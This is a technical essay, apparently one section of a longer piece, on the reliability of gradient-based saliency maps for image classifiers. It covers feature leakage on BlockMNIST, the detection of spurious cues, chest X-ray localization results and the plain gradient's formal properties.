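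Guided backpropagation also looked convincing because its maps resembled the image, so resemblance can't be the test of a good explanation. Unlike guided backpropagation, a robust network's gradient correctly predicts how small changes to the image affect the network's output.

Robust training also seems to reduce the problem of cancelling noise. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) proves that, for two classes with Gaussian distributions, robust training brings a linear classifier's gradient closer to the line between the class averages. In the example of Kindermans and colleagues, that line would point along the first pixel. An attacker who shifts each pixel by 0.1 can change $x_1 - x_2$ by 0.2, but can change $x_1$ alone by only 0.1. Robust training therefore favours smaller weights on the second pixel, although less of the noise then cancels.

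Kim, Seo and Jeon (2019), in *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability*, found that adversarial training involves a trade-off between test accuracy and the quality of the gradients. A clean map from a retrained network may be a good reason to use that network, but it reveals little about how an ordinary network already in use makes its decisions.

### When the right pixels are known

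*Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (2021) tests the gradient on images where the informative pixels are known in advance. Each image in its BlockMNIST dataset has two blocks, one above the other. One block contains a digit that determines the label, and the other a pattern with no information about the label. The digit can be in either the top or the bottom block.

Gradient maps of ordinary networks highlighted the uninformative block as well as the digit. The paper calls this feature leakage, meaning that the map for one image marks places where the informative features appear in other images. In adversarially trained networks, the gradients were concentrated on the digit.

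A linear model shows how leakage can arise. Let the informative block be 1 or −1, depending on the class, and the other block be 0. The model $x_{\text{top}} + x_{\text{bottom}}$ classifies every image correctly, and its gradient is (1, 1) whichever block contains the digit. For the image (1, 0), multiplying the gradient by the input gives (1, 0), which correctly identifies the top block. A deep network could in principle adapt its gradient to each image by switching ReLUs on and off, but the paper proves that leakage also occurs in very wide networks with one hidden layer, on a simplified version of the data.

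The paper also retrains networks on four ordinary image collections, keeping either only the highest-ranked pixels or only the lowest-ranked ones in each image. If the map ranks pixels well, the highest-ranked ones should be more useful for learning the labels. This was true for gradients of adversarially trained networks, but it could fail badly for those of ordinary networks.

These results show a limit of the randomization tests. Randomizing the model's weights would change the gradient (1, 1), so the map would pass, even though it doesn't show which half of the image contains the digit.

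### Finding faults in a network

People often want a saliency map to check whether a network relies on something it shouldn't. In their 2020 debugging study, Adebayo and colleagues planted such a fault by placing the birds and dogs in their pictures on backgrounds that gave away the label. The maps they tested could reveal that the network relied on the background. This is a favourable case, because the researchers knew what to look for and the cue covered a large, visible area.

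Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues made the task more realistic in *Post hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022). They again trained networks to rely on planted cues, such as a small text tag, a stripe or a blurred background, but now assumed that the person reading the maps didn't know what the cue was. The explanations they tested, including saliency maps, were ineffective at revealing an unknown cue, especially one as hard to see as the blur.

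They also found false alarms, in which a saliency map highlighted a cue that the network had learned not to rely on. A suspicious bright region therefore needs a separate test, like the one researchers ran on the watermarks in the carton photographs.

### Locating abnormalities in chest X-rays

In *Assessing the Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (2021), Arun, Gaw and colleagues tested eight saliency methods, including the plain gradient, guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, on chest X-rays from two public collections. One collection has outlines of pneumothorax (air around a collapsed lung), and the other has boxes around signs of pneumonia.

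They checked how well each map located the abnormality, whether it changed when they randomized the network's weights, and whether it stayed similar when they retrained the same network or used a different design. They measured localization by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 if every pixel of the abnormality ranks above every pixel outside it. For comparison, they trained networks directly on the outlines or boxes.

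| Task | Eight saliency methods | Network trained to locate the abnormality |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax | 0.024 to 0.224 | 0.404 |
| Pneumonia | 0.160 to 0.519 | 0.596 |

All eight methods failed at least one of the checks. Five failed the weight randomization test on the pneumothorax data and two failed it on the pneumonia data, so whether a method passes can depend on the task. For locating abnormalities, Arun and colleagues recommend using a network trained to do so.

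The comparison somewhat favors the locating networks, which learned from annotations that the classifiers didn't have. It is still the right comparison for a hospital that has such annotations. The maps may have been faithful despite their low scores, since the classifiers may have relied on other parts of the X-ray. But given those scores, a doctor shouldn't treat the bright region as the site of the disease.

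### How a 2026 survey classes these failures

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* treats most such failures as consequences of a method's mathematical assumptions. These entries from its classification apply to gradient maps:

| Failure | Cause | Suggested remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Saturation | The gradient is close to zero | Average along a path, or compare with a reference |
| Shattering | The gradient varies rapidly | SmoothGrad |
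| Adversarial manipulation | Small alterations can change the gradient a lot | Smooth the map or limit how fast it can change |
| Disagreement between methods | The methods measure different quantities | Compare them under the same settings |

Its list of eight failures omits cancelling noise and shifted scores. The accompanying checklist helps with shifted scores because researchers who follow it would state whether they explained a class score or a probability. They would also include at least one randomization test, one measure of faithfulness and one of stability.

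The survey also compares methods by nine formal properties and lists the plain gradient as having three of them. An input that doesn't affect the function's output gets a value of zero, two networks that compute the same function get the same map, and the map of a weighted sum of two functions is the weighted sum of their maps. The last property holds only if the map keeps its signs. Guided backpropagation has none of the three.

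The shifted scores don't contradict the second property. The altered VGG-19 gave the same probabilities as the original but different class scores, and a gradient of class scores should reflect that difference.

### The question that a gradient answers

In most of these examples, the gradient itself was correct. Ghorbani and colleagues say that in their own attacks, the maps from before and after the alteration each correctly describe the network's sensitivity at the image used, and they attribute the difference between the maps to the network. On this view, a fragile map correctly shows that the network's response to small changes varies between nearly identical images.

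The gradient also passes a test that some more elaborate methods fail. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017) compares two networks, one that takes MNIST images with pixel values from 0 to 1 and one that takes the same images with every value lowered by 1. The second network's bias is adjusted to cancel the shift, so both networks give identical outputs. With one pixel, the networks could be $2x + 1$ and $2x + 3$. A white pixel is 1 in the first version and 0 in the second, and both networks give 3. The gradient is 2 in both cases, but gradient × input is 2 for the first network and 0 for the second. Guided backpropagation also passes, because the shift changes neither the weights nor which units are active.

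The plain gradient therefore reliably measures how the score would respond to a tiny change in each pixel. This makes it the right tool for finding the small alterations that fool a network, for example. But it may be accurate only for changes too small to matter. At $x = 0$, the rippling function has a slope of 3. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and the pixel is brightened by four of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file, the output should rise by 0.047 based on that slope, but it actually rises by 0.016.
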